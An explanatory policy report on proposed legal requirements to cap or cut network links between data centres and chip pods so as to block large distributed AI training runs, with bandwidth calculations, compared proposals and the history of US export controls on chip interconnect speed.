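# Requiring isolation between data centres to prevent distributed AI training

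## How AI training uses networks within and between data centres

An isolation requirement is a legal duty to cut, cap or control the network links between data centres, or between groups of chips inside one data centre, so that the chips on either side cannot train an AI model together. Proponents want governments to be able to halt or limit the training of new large models while existing models stay in service, for instance under an international agreement whose members must show one another that nobody is conducting a prohibited training run. Counting chips does not show whether such a run is under way, because the same chips both train models and answer users' requests (called inference). However, chips exchange more data during training than during inference. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) therefore proposes limiting the traffic between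 groups of chips to a level that is ample for inference but makes a large training run prohibitively slow.

### Chips, nodes, pods and sites

The chips are mostly Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's equivalent, tensor processing units (TPUs). No single chip can hold a large model, so companies wire many together in layers. A node is one server, or a small self-contained set of servers, with several chips in it. A pod is a group of nodes joined by very fast links, which a legal limit would treat as one unit. A cluster is all the networked chips that can work together on one task. It can fill a building, a campus or, increasingly, several campuses in different states. Interconnect means the networks that carry data between chips at any layer, and bandwidth is the amount of data a link can carry per second.

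Bandwidth is highest inside a data centre, lower between data centres, and far lower over the ordinary internet. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) gives figures for the inside of the company's Fairwater data centres, the first two of which are in Wisconsin and near Atlanta. The research notes *Multicluster training* quote a figure for the fibre between sites that Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, gave at a company conference in 2025. For the ordinary internet, Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) takes a household connection as the hard case for someone who trains in secret. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, uses a business connection as its comparison.

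| Link | Data per second | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Between chips in one 72-GPU rack | 1.8 terabytes | Microsoft |
| Between chips in different racks on one site | 100 gigabytes | Microsoft |
| Between sites, dedicated fibre | up to 50 terabytes for the whole network | *Multicluster training* |
| Between sites, business internet | 1.25 gigabytes for the whole site | Epoch AI |
| Between sites, household internet | 0.0125 gigabytes for the whole site | Rahman |

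(Microsoft gives no unit of time for its rack figure, but per second is the only sensible reading.) If 100,000 chips share the dedicated fibre's 50 terabytes per second, each gets half a gigabyte per second, a two-hundredth of its bandwidth between racks on its own site. A Fairwater site is designed for hundreds of thousands of chips, so each chip's share could be even smaller.

Google's network layers are different sizes. *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2026) describes a "superpod" of 9,600 TPUs, a single network of 134,000 TPUs in one data centre, and a training cluster of more than one million TPUs across several sites. The superpod has 133 times as many chips as Microsoft's rack. A rule that exempted all traffic inside "a pod" would therefore permit very different amounts of training, depending on whose hardware it covered.

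### What happens in one training step

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Pretraining, the first and most communication-heavy stage of training, sets them by repeating one procedure over a very large body of text, and each repetition is called a step.

A training step begins with the forward pass, in which the chips run a batch of text through the model's layers to predict each next token (a word or part of one). Batches are big. Epoch AI gives a maximum of 63 million tokens for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. In the backward pass, the chips work back through the layers from the prediction errors and compute how much to change each parameter, and in which direction. These values form the gradient, which has one entry per parameter. Large runs keep many copies of the model, each on its own group of chips and with its own share of the batch, so each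 copy produces a different gradient. The groups combine these gradients in an operation called an all-reduce, which gives every copy the same total. The chips update the parameters and start the next step only after the all-reduce finishes.

Every copy waits for the total, so the slowest link limits how fast all of them can proceed. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud, explains in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that a bottleneck anywhere leaves the rest of the GPUs idle. The traffic also comes in bursts. Siman-Tov and Singh (2026), in *Introducing Virgo Network, Google’s scale-out AI data center fabric*, show a training workload that fills a link for less than a millisecond at a time, and Google now carries chip-to-chip traffic on a separate network from storage and ordinary computing. A protocol vital to large AI clusters cannot tolerate the loss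 of a single packet, according to CircleID's *NANOG 97 Explores the Networking Challenges Behind the AI Boom* (2026). OpenAI developed its own protocol with five hardware and cloud companies, and says in *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) that the aims were speed and resilience.

Data parallelism runs whole copies of the model side by side. The copies exchange gradients once per step, in a volume equal to the size of the model. In a common variant, the chips split the parameters between them to save memory, so they must also send each other parameters during the forward pass.

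A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers also split each copy across chips. Tensor parallelism splits individual matrix multiplications. Each chip computes a partial result, and the chips must combine these results within every layer, in both the forward and backward passes, before the next layer can begin. This traffic is the most demanding, so engineers normally keep it on the fast links inside a node. Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different chips. The network carries activations (the intermediate values passed between layers) forward and the matching gradients back. This is much less data, since it flows only where one chip's layers end and another's begin. Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Different chips hold different experts, so in every such layer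 each token's activations travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results travel back.

Inference also uses these last three methods, because a model too large for one chip has to be split across several whether it is being trained or used. Sarbakysh and Moskvin put the group that has to communicate closely at dozens or low hundreds of chips in both cases. But inference has no backward pass and no gradients, and copies of the model don't need to exchange anything. An isolation requirement depends on this difference. If the boundary surrounds a group of chips just large enough to hold one model, all the communication between chips that inference needs stays inside it, while the gradients of a training run with many copies have to cross it.

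### Training traffic against inference traffic

How much has to cross? Sarbakysh and Moskvin work it out for DeepSeek-R1, an openly released model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes (16 bits) per number, its gradients come to

671 × 10^9 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.34 × 10^12 bytes,

or about 1.3 terabytes per step. A node both sends and receives that amount, which makes about 2.7 terabytes. With ten seconds as a reasonable length for a step, the average is about 2.7 × 10^11 bytes per second, and the authors round down to 10^11. For inference they assume 10,000 tokens per second per chip, which is about the most that measurements by the research firm SemiAnalysis show for this model. A node of 72 chips, at two bytes per token, then needs

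72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 × 10^6 bytes per second,

or roughly 10^6. Training takes about 100,000 times as much bandwidth. Through a link with a cap of 10^6 bytes per second, one exchange of gradients would last more than fifteen days, and a run consists of a great many steps.

Aaron Scher, who had earlier co-written a proposal for such limits, supervised the work, so the estimate comes from a source sympathetic to them. But the arithmetic is easy to check, and a gap of five orders of magnitude would remain large even if the inputs were rough. If a step took a minute instead of ten seconds, the gap would shrink by a factor of six. If ten nodes shared one copy of the model and each sent only its tenth of the gradients, training would still need about 10,000 times as much.

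The result depends mainly on the assumptions that training adjusts every parameter, that the copies exchange gradients after every step, and that gradients are not compressed below 16 bits. The last two do not hold for low-communication training, in which groups of chips work alone for many steps between exchanges of compressed updates. The first does not hold for techniques that adjust only a small fraction of the parameters. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, consists largely of inference, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin concede that limits on the interconnect may not be effective against it. A run small enough to fit inside one node sends no traffic across the boundary.

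The inference figure assumes that the model handles text, fits on one node and is already loaded there. At two bytes each, the weights, or parameters, of DeepSeek-R1 take up as much space as its gradients, so loading them through the same link would also take fifteen days. Any usable cap therefore needs an exception or a separate procedure for loading. Commercial services also often spread inference over many nodes, and they use optimisations that the figure does not account for.

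### Why companies join data centres

Companies would prefer to keep each training run on one site, because long links are much slower than short ones. They use several sites mainly because of electricity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power demand of the largest runs at well above 100 megawatts, which is about what 80,000 households use, and cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Few places can supply that much. According to Epoch AI, American grid operators take more than 55 months to process a request for a connection above 200 megawatts. Utilities also prefer several smaller loads in different regions to one very large contract, because an AI company may go bankrupt and leave them with power lines that nobody else in the region needs.

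Land is scarce for similar reasons, and Microsoft cites both land and power as its reasons for building the second Fairwater site so far from the first. Where chips are already installed also matters. The research notes *GPT 4.5* quote Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the computing power needed for GPT-4.5 "was not available as part of one cluster" and that OpenAI therefore turned to "multicluster training". Microsoft also advertises its fibre network as a way to combine supercomputers of different generations.

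Epoch AI designed a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run. The design puts a data centre beside each of 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and joins the data centres in a ring with 4,800 km of fibre. Ten gigawatts would power about 51,000 racks of 72 chips, or 3.7 million GPUs. In 100 days these could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP (arithmetic operations, whose total is the usual measure of a run's size), about 100 times as many as went into Grok 4, the largest run when the study came out. As a stress test, Epoch AI assumed that all of this computing power would go to pretraining one model with 72 trillion parameters. It expects that in practice much of it would go to reinforcement learning and generating training data, which are both easier to spread across data centres.

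The sites in this design use data parallelism, in which each site computes a gradient on its share of the batch and exchanges the result around the ring. Based on an extrapolation from published experiments, increasing the batch beyond about 1.1 billion tokens brings little further benefit. At that batch size, the run's 2,000 trillion tokens require about 1.8 million steps, which leaves 4.8 seconds per step in a 100-day run. Epoch AI allows 5% of that time, about a quarter of a second, for the exchange. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel through 4,800 km of fibre. The gradients, at 16 bits per parameter, total about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is 10^15 bits), which a link of 6 petabits per second carries in about 190 milliseconds. Together, these delays fit within the time allowed. Even if the chips did no useful work during the exchange, the run would finish at most five days later than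 on a single site.

A link of six petabits per second has 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA and 15 times what Guthrie claimed for Microsoft's whole network. It is still cheap compared with the data centres themselves: Epoch AI estimates about $410 million for the link ($290 million for laying the fibre and $120 million for switches), against some $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the racks. This estimate leaves out the difficulty of obtaining permits in many states, which Epoch AI expects to be considerable.

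Distance and cost will therefore not stop large sites from training a model together, so anyone who wants to prevent this needs a rule. But a rule that covers only the links between sites would achieve little. On Epoch AI's assumptions, a single one-gigawatt site, a tenth of the total, would perform 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, ten times the compute used to train Grok 4. A limit meant to prevent training runs of that size or smaller has to apply within sites too.

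Epoch AI predicted that companies would build the largest single campuses they could and link them only when they had to, especially for training runs above 10 gigawatts. Companies have already laid fibre between sites, sooner than Epoch AI predicted, though there is little public proof that a leading model has been trained across long distances. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it had connected its Wisconsin and Atlanta sites so that both could work on one training job. According to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, the sites are roughly 700 miles apart. Microsoft says the network has 120,000 miles of dedicated fibre, some new and some it already owned. It does not name a model that it has trained across the two sites.

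*Gemini 2.5*, Google's technical report on the models of that name, describes data-parallel training over several pods of 8,960 TPUs each, "distributed across multiple datacenters". Epoch AI suspects that these were two to four buildings near one another, perhaps on one campus, in which case the run would be little evidence about training over long distances. In April 2026, Vahdat and Lohmeyer described a network that can connect a million TPUs across sites, but they reported no completed training run of that size.

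According to Epoch AI, Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart in a test in May 2025. Nvidia also sells network equipment for this purpose, called Spectrum-XGS, and claims that it makes communication between chips in different data centres 1.9 times as fast. Kryś and colleagues count OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example of training across several data centres, but it is unclear from Tootoonchian's remark whether the clusters used to train it were on separate sites.

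### Multi-data-centre and decentralised training

All of these companies own or rent a few very large sites and join them with private fibre. A different movement tries to train models over the ordinary internet, on chips that many people contribute. Kryś and colleagues say that policy debates confuse the two, and they propose separate names. They use "distributed training", or alternatively "multi-data centre training", for a run over physically distant sites that one central entity coordinates, and "decentralised training" for a run on community-provided chips without a central coordinator. Epoch AI, for example, calls its 23-site design "decentralized", but "multi-data centre training" is a clearer name because a single company would run it.

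Decentralised training works under much tighter network limits. Epoch AI calculates that a business connection of 10 gigabits per second, with a delay of 100 milliseconds, can send the gradients of a model with only 560 million parameters in one second. (The delay leaves 0.9 seconds, enough to send 9 gigabits, and each parameter takes 16 bits.) Decentralised projects therefore rely on low-communication training. The start-ups Prime Intellect and Nous Research have pretrained models of about 10 billion parameters on GPUs on different continents, and in Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 the participants synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* puts the largest such runs at about a thousandth of the computing power that went into Grok 4.

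A private fibre link between two campuses has an owner and two known ends, so a regulator can name them in an order to disconnect it. Volunteers who train a model together over the internet have no dedicated link to disconnect. The movement's stated goal is a network in which participants' machines coordinate directly, so that no single operator could stop a run. Kryś and colleagues note that nobody has yet built a fully decentralised version.

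Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed from decentralised training by who coordinates the run, but for an isolation requirement the type of link matters at least as much. Rahman examines a well-funded developer who hides a large run across many small sites, each with no more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, linked by household internet connections. This counts as distributed training under Kryś and colleagues' definitions because one party coordinates everything. For a regulator trying to cut the links, however, it resembles a decentralised run, because the sites use ordinary internet connections instead of private fibre.

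## What an isolation requirement could consist of

### Cutting and capping the links between sites

The bluntest isolation requirement would order companies to disconnect the private fibre between their data centres. Microsoft, for example, would have to disconnect its Wisconsin site from its Atlanta site. Complying would require no new equipment. But each site still needs an internet connection to receive users' requests and send back answers, and two sites can send each other gradients over those connections. Removing the fibre therefore slows a joint training run, but stopping one would also require a cap on the traffic entering and leaving each site.

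A bandwidth cap of this kind applies to all traffic entering or leaving a site. The operator would install devices that throttle traffic where the site's network connects to outside networks, or reprogram the devices already there. Dark Reading's *What Using Security to Regulate AI Chips Could Look Like* (2024) mentions one existing tool, P4, a programming language that controls how routers and switches handle traffic. Old sites could comply as easily as new ones. Choosing the limit is harder because it has to leave enough bandwidth for all of the site's inference.

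### The largest site sets the largest run

Neither rule touches the network inside a site, so a company could still carry out any run that fits on its largest one. Take a campus with 500,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses computing power as a number of Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. Chips in a large run achieve roughly 40% of their maximum rate: Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design for limits inside data centres, cites 38 to 43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an openly released model with 405 billion parameters. A run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, then comes to

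500,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP.

Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for Grok 4 was 5 × 10^26, less than a third of that. The company could also extend the run, and the total would grow in proportion.

A rule about links between sites therefore needs a second rule that either caps the size of a site or limits the links between pods inside it. On the same assumptions, a cap of about 145,000 H100-equivalents would prevent a site from matching Grok 4's training compute in 100 days. To keep a 100-day run below 10^25 FLOP, the level above which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, the cap would be about 2,900. For runs that last a year, the caps fall to about 40,000 and 800.

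A size cap would force Microsoft to remove most of the chips from a Fairwater site or to divide the site internally. The law would also have to define "site", because the neighbouring buildings in which Google may have trained Gemini 2.5 could count as one site or several.

### Limits between pods

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how an operator could divide a site without moving chips elsewhere. The operator would group the chips into pods of 128 H100s. Chips within a pod would communicate at the usual 400 gigabits per second or more. Network equipment at the pod's edge would have a physical switch that allows either full speed or only 1 megabit per second. Inspectors could check the switch's position in person or by camera, without access to the operator's code, data or model weights.

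The pod size is based on Llama 3.1 405B. Meta spread each copy of the model over 128 chips for most of its pretraining. About ten chips can hold a model of this kind for inference, but larger groups serve users more efficiently. A pod of 128 H100s running on its own for 100 days at 40% utilisation performs about 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Scher and Thiergart add that an operator with much smaller pods, such as four chips each, could also show that it was not running very large models, because these would need fast links between many more chips.

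To find the cap, they first work out what ordinary data-parallel training of the Llama model needs. The gradients take up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and a pod spends about 6.2 seconds on its share of a batch:

810 gigabytes / 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 gigabytes per second in each direction.

For inference, they scale up the 5,000 input tokens per second that Meta reported on 16 chips, which gives 40,000 for a pod. Seventeen bits are enough to pick out one token from the model's vocabulary of 128,000:

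40,000 × 17 bits ≈ 85 kilobytes per second.

Output requires only about 17 kilobytes per second, because models generate text more slowly than they read it. One proposal is for regulators to set separate caps for incoming and outgoing traffic.

Training needs 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference, and a cap almost anywhere in that gap would severely slow ordinary training. Scher and Thiergart set their cap near the bottom because low-communication training needs much less bandwidth. They infer from experiments with DiLoCo, the best-known family of such methods, that pods could exchange updates 100 times less often, and from work on compression that each update could be 100 times smaller. Together these reduce the requirement from 131 gigabytes to 13.1 megabytes per second. They want the cap to make even this kind of training about 100 times slower, so they settle on 125 kilobytes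 (1 megabit) per second in each direction, which is one and a half times what inference needs.

The two factors of 100 are the weakest step. The main DiLoCo results come from models of about a billion parameters or fewer, and the compression result comes from fine-tuning a trained model. Scher and Thiergart call the adjustment for these factors a large source of error. They also check pipeline parallelism between pods. Even for a model designed to keep its activations small, the cap would allow only 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression, compared with 2.6 million in Meta's run.

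At the capped speed, loading the Llama model into a pod would take 75 days. The operator would therefore set the switch to full speed periodically, for instance every 48 hours. Pods could also exchange gradients during these full-speed periods, but at 6.2 seconds per step they would have to train independently for about 28,000 steps between exchanges. The DiLoCo experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite went up to 500 steps between exchanges.

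Existing data centres could adopt the design. Scher and Thiergart put the time at less than a year in their summary table and less than two years in their detailed discussion, where they expect that someone will have to develop the switch. Unplugging cables would also work, though they doubt it is a good long-term solution. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses the shorter estimate and mentions low-throughput cables as a quick way to impose the limit. Ordinary cables would be far too fast, since standard Ethernet carries at least 1 gigabit per second, a thousand times the cap.

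By the same figures, a cap at the edge of a large site is much weaker. Inference traffic grows with the number of chips inside the boundary, but the gradients of a given model stay the same size. A site with 500,000 H100s contains about 3,900 pods' worth of chips, and at 85 kilobytes per second for each, its text inference needs about 330 megabytes per second. Low-communication training of the Llama model between two such sites would need only 13.1 megabytes per second, so a site-wide cap that left text inference alone would not slow it down. With the same step time and the same two factors of 100, the cap would leave room to train a model of up to about 10 trillion parameters across sites. This is rough, since it extrapolates a long way from results on small models, but it suggests that a cap on traffic between sites works only if the sites are small or the cap is low enough to restrict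 inference as well.

### The proposed numbers

Other proposals set very different caps. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a default of 1 to 10 megabits per second between nodes, which an operator could negotiate upwards by showing that its inference needs more. After small-scale tests, they also propose a hard limit of 1 megabyte per second. Lucid Computing recommends 1 gigabit per second for a pod of one rack with 72 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips. The loosest cap, which is also the oldest, is less than 1 gigabyte per second between chips outside an authorised pod. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes this proposal, which goes back to a request for comment from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that administers American export controls.

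| Proposal | Boundary | Limit as stated | Megabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Edge of a pod of 128 H100s, each direction | 1 megabit/s | 0.125 |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin, default | Between nodes | 1–10 megabits/s | 0.125–1.25 |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin, hard limit | Between nodes | 1 megabyte/s | 1 |
| Lucid Computing | Edge of a pod of 72 GB200s, each direction, averaged over a minute | 1 gigabit/s | 125 |
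| Export-control proposal, described by Ansari | Between chips outside an authorised pod | under 1 gigabyte/s | under 1,000 |

The export-control figure would hardly have constrained Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B. If the figure applies to each chip separately, a pod of 128 chips could exchange almost 128 gigabytes per second with the outside. Training the model with no attempt to save bandwidth needs 131 gigabytes per second.

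The caps at the other end of the table may be too tight for some current models. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate 1.4 megabytes per second for text inference on a node of 72 chips, which is above their own default range and eleven times the cap that Scher and Thiergart chose in 2024. Much of the difference comes from the choice of model, which is DeepSeek-R1 for the newer figure and Llama 3.1 405B for the older one. DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, while Llama 3.1 405B uses all of them, so the same chips can process many more tokens per second with DeepSeek-R1. A cap written into a statute could soon be out of date as models and chips change, so a regulator would need the power to revise it.

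Lucid Computing's cap is a thousand times as high as Scher and Thiergart's because it allows for more kinds of inference. Its newer rack can read about 450,000 tokens per second, or 1.8 megabytes at four bytes per token. Encryption and formatting roughly triple that. A workload with many images needs 30 to 60 megabytes per second, and the company at least doubles the result so that honest operators never notice the cap.

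But the cap of 125 megabytes per second is nearly ten times what Scher and Thiergart's low-communication version of the Llama run requires. A GB200 rack would complete its steps five or six times as fast as their pod and so exchange updates more often, but at about 75 megabytes per second it would still stay under the cap. Lucid Computing accepts that its design offers weaker guarantees for models smaller than today's largest. The company aims to prevent the training of a model ten times as large as those, with about 60 trillion parameters. The data needed to train such a model would fill the memory of 36 to 71 racks, so the racks would have to communicate constantly, which the cap would slow down.

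The design also includes a router that sends each request to a randomly chosen pod, so that one pod cannot reliably pass activations to another. The company estimates that, with all these measures, training would take at least 350 times as many chips or 350 times as long. It says that Anthropic's AI model Claude produced the analysis behind these figures, and that nobody has yet built the system or tried to defeat it.

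How low the cap must be depends on what the rule is meant to prevent. Preventing the training of any new model of Llama's size or larger requires a cap so low that it rules out some legitimate services, and Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that image and video generation might not fit under theirs. A cap high enough to leave legitimate services unaffected would stop only the training of models too large for a single pod.

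### Chips built to a fixed set

Limits that rely on swapping network equipment can be undone by swapping it back. Scher and Thiergart see this as a strength, because governments could lift the limits quickly if large training runs became safe, and as a weakness, because a country that left an agreement could do the same. In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, proposed a "fixed set", in which each chip would communicate at full speed only with a set group of authorised chips and slowly with all others. This limit would be harder to undo because it is built into the chip itself.

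Sastry and colleagues, a group from universities and OpenAI, made a related proposal the same year. According to Dark Reading, they wanted to limit the bandwidth of chip clusters rather than cut off access to chips, because a cutoff would do more damage to AI performance, and they left the choice of limit to further research.

Chip-level limits would require chip makers to act. Nathan Brookwood, an industry analyst, told Dark Reading he doubted that they would cooperate, since they compete on speed. Only part of the technology exists. Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100 already has very fast links to other chips in its group, but nothing in it enforces a slow connection to chips outside it. He rates chip-level limits as speculative and external limits on cluster size as "near-term", meaning that the external limits need engineering but no fundamental research. For on-chip controls in general,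 he cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and four more years before enough of the world's chips have them. Until then, operators could keep using older chips without such limits.

Scher and Thiergart discuss an intermediate option that would work with existing chips, in which a manufacturer would seal each chip or server in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small secure processor. This processor would encrypt everything the chip sends, so that only approved chips could read it. They expect a version for existing hardware to take one to three years. The enclosure would serve the same purpose as a fixed set, but an international body could change the approved group later by updating the processor's software. The processor could also run other checks, such as counting the operations a chip performs. Al Ramiah and colleagues consider such counting essential, and recommend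 fixed sets only alongside controls on total computing power, because a developer could split one large run among several permitted groups.

### Permission and monitoring

A regulator could also leave the network alone and require companies to obtain a licence, or at least give notice, before they join two sites. The owner would report the number and type of chips at each site and how much data the link can carry. The regulator could then refuse any connection that brought the combined computing power above a threshold. Under this rule, Microsoft would have had to file before it connected its Wisconsin and Atlanta sites. The rule would also need a deadline for registering existing links.

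Ansari considers licences for training runs rather than for links, and thinks the version based on reporting could be deployed now. A link is in one respect easier to license than a run, because it stays in place. But a link approved for inference or backups can also carry gradients, so a licence needs conditions on how the owner uses the link and some way to check them. Sites that train together over the ordinary internet have no new link to report, so they would escape the rule unless it covered joint training by any route.

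Monitoring is the lightest option. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's scheme, the operator (the "prover") has to show compliance to an outside auditor (the "verifier"). The verifier supplies a small program that counts the data each node sends and receives. The prover installs it on every node and sends the counts to the verifier, live or in periodic reports. One alarm goes off when traffic exceeds 2 gigabytes in an hour, an average of about 0.6 megabytes per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that the scheme would take an engineering team a couple of weeks and require no capital spending. A company could start voluntarily before any law required it. However, they concede that a dishonest prover could easily falsify the counts, because the program runs on the prover's own machines.

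A network tap is a stronger form of monitoring because it copies the traffic itself, so an inspector can rerun a sample of the requests on separate chips and check that the answers match. Lucid Computing agrees that taps used this way can give better assurance than a cap, but they require the parties to trust the inspector's chips with model weights and users' data. A cap slows a distributed training run from the first step, whereas under either kind of monitoring the run can go ahead at full speed until somebody intervenes.

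| Option | What it limits | Who must act | Can existing sites comply? | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect fibre between sites | Private links between sites | Site and network owners | Yes | No development needed |
| Cap at the edge of a site | All traffic in or out of the site | Site operators | Yes | Throttling equipment already exists |
| Cap between pods | Traffic between groups of chips | Site operators, equipment makers, inspectors | Yes | Under one or two years (Scher and Thiergart) |
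| Secure processor beside each chip | Which chips can read one another's data | Hardware makers, site operators | Yes, after enclosing the chips | One to three years (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Fixed set built into the chip | Fast communication outside a set group | Chip makers | Only with new chips | 18 months to four years, plus four to spread (Ansari) |
| Licence or notice | New connections between sites | Legislators, regulators, site owners | Yes, by registering existing links | Time to pass the law and set up the office |
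| Monitoring by software | Nothing directly | Site operators, auditors | Yes | A couple of weeks of engineering work (Sarbakysh and Moskvin) |

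## What governments have already regulated about links between AI chips

As of October 2026, no statute, regulation or treaty in force seems to require isolation in any of these forms. There is no known pending bill that would do so either, although a minor one could easily have been missed. The closest thing to a treaty text is a draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, and it relies mainly on registering and monitoring clusters. Al Ramiah and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that governments had focused on how people use AI and had left the computing infrastructure behind it largely unregulated.

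In 2022, American officials used the speed of links between chips to decide which chips needed a licence for export to China. In 2023, they used it to decide which clusters companies had to report. Neither rule restricted how the owner of a set of chips could connect them.

### The 600-gigabyte export criterion

The Bureau of Industry and Security's export rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), came first. The Bureau wanted to limit China's access to computing power for weapons design, military planning and surveillance. Exporters needed a licence to send China any chip that met two conditions, and the Bureau would refuse most applications by default.

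One condition concerned links. A chip met it if its "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate", the total rate at which it could send and receive data over all its inputs and outputs, was at least 600 gigabytes per second, not counting traffic to and from its working memory. Chips "programmable" to reach that rate also met the condition, so a manufacturer could not avoid the licence with a software limit that the buyer could later remove.

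The other condition was a processing score of at least 4,800. To get the score, an exporter multiplied the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation:

300 trillion operations × 16 bits = 600 trillion operations × 8 bits = 4,800.

Requiring both conditions makes sense if the concern is large clusters, because a fast chip with slow links is less useful in a cluster. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls* summarises a lower tier of the same rule, which covered chips with either a transfer rate of 150 gigabytes per second or a modest processing speed. But that tier applied to countries such as Iran and North Korea, and did not restrict ordinary sales to China.

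A chip needed a licence for export to China only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia made versions with slower links. Its A100 chip performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, for a score of 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. By November 2022, a month after the rule, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but links of 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 followed in 2023. For AI purposes, it was the same as the H100 except that its links ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900.

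The 2022 rule slowed the links between chips inside one server, which usually holds eight. Traffic between servers goes through separate network adapters and switches, at about 50 gigabytes per second per chip in a typical H100 cluster, and the rule did not restrict that equipment. When the Bureau of Industry and Security updated the rule a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it confirmed that it had never meant to cover telecommunications equipment. A router or switch would fall outside these controls even if its performance met the thresholds. An isolation requirement would slow traffic at the edge of a pod or site rather than inside the server.

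### Why the Bureau removed the criterion

The Bureau of Industry and Security removed the transfer rate from its criteria for controlled chips in October 2023. In its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), it cited public comments, recent technological developments, and an analysis of how the earlier rule had affected national security. In the rule itself, the Bureau explained that it had learned that some chips not covered by the 2022 controls could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled chips.

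Under the new text, a score of 4,800 is enough by itself to require a licence. The A800, at 4,992, and the H800, at about 15,800, both exceed that. The Bureau also introduced "performance density", which is roughly the score divided by the area of the chip. A chip that scores as little as 1,600 needs a licence if its density is at least 5.92. An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily said this was meant to stop buyers from connecting many smaller chips to get similar performance.

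(The 2023 rule contains a contradiction on this point. In reply to a request for a clearer definition of the transfer rate, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it was retaining that parameter. But the new thresholds, as the same document sets them out, contain no transfer rate, and the press release says that the Bureau removed it. The reply is probably a drafting error.)

The Bureau published no measurements of how much the slower links had hindered Chinese developers, but within a year of choosing the criterion it concluded that chips designed around it were too useful to export. One reason they remained useful is that the restriction was mild. Manufacturers could still sell any amount of processing power with links just below 600 gigabytes per second, so the restriction took away only a third of the A100's link speed and a little over half of the H100's. By contrast, the caps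 proposed for pods would reduce traffic by a factor of thousands or more.

In April 2025 the United States again made link speed a criterion for export licences. Nvidia had designed another chip for China, the H20, which had much less processing power than the H800 but kept links at the full 900 gigabytes per second. Its score of about 2,400 was low enough to avoid the 2023 licence requirement. Nvidia told investors that the government now required a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The stated concern was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July 2025 Nvidia said that the government had assured it of licences for the H20. The Bureau has also asked for comment on the proposal that Ansari describes, which would limit fast communication to an authorised pod. That rule would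 govern how chips are built for export and would not separate data centres in the United States.

### What DeepSeek-V3 shows

DeepSeek-V3 is the obvious test of the 2022 criterion. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the model in December 2024, and its technical report describes training on 2,048 H800s, the chips that Nvidia had made to comply with the rule. Pretraining took less than two months. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, that comes to

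6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

DeepSeek's engineers adapted the model and the training software to their network. During training, they avoided tensor parallelism, the method with the heaviest traffic. They restricted each token to experts on at most four servers to reduce traffic on the slower network between servers. They also set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication, and scheduled the work so that chips could compute and communicate at the same time.

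The resulting model was competitive with leading American models of the time, so cutting link speed by a little over half did not prevent a capable team from training a strong model. Some of the burden was extra engineering work, but DeepSeek published its methods, so a regulator cannot count on other developers needing as much. Nobody outside the company knows how much time or money the slower links added, because nobody has trained the same model on unmodified H100s for comparison.

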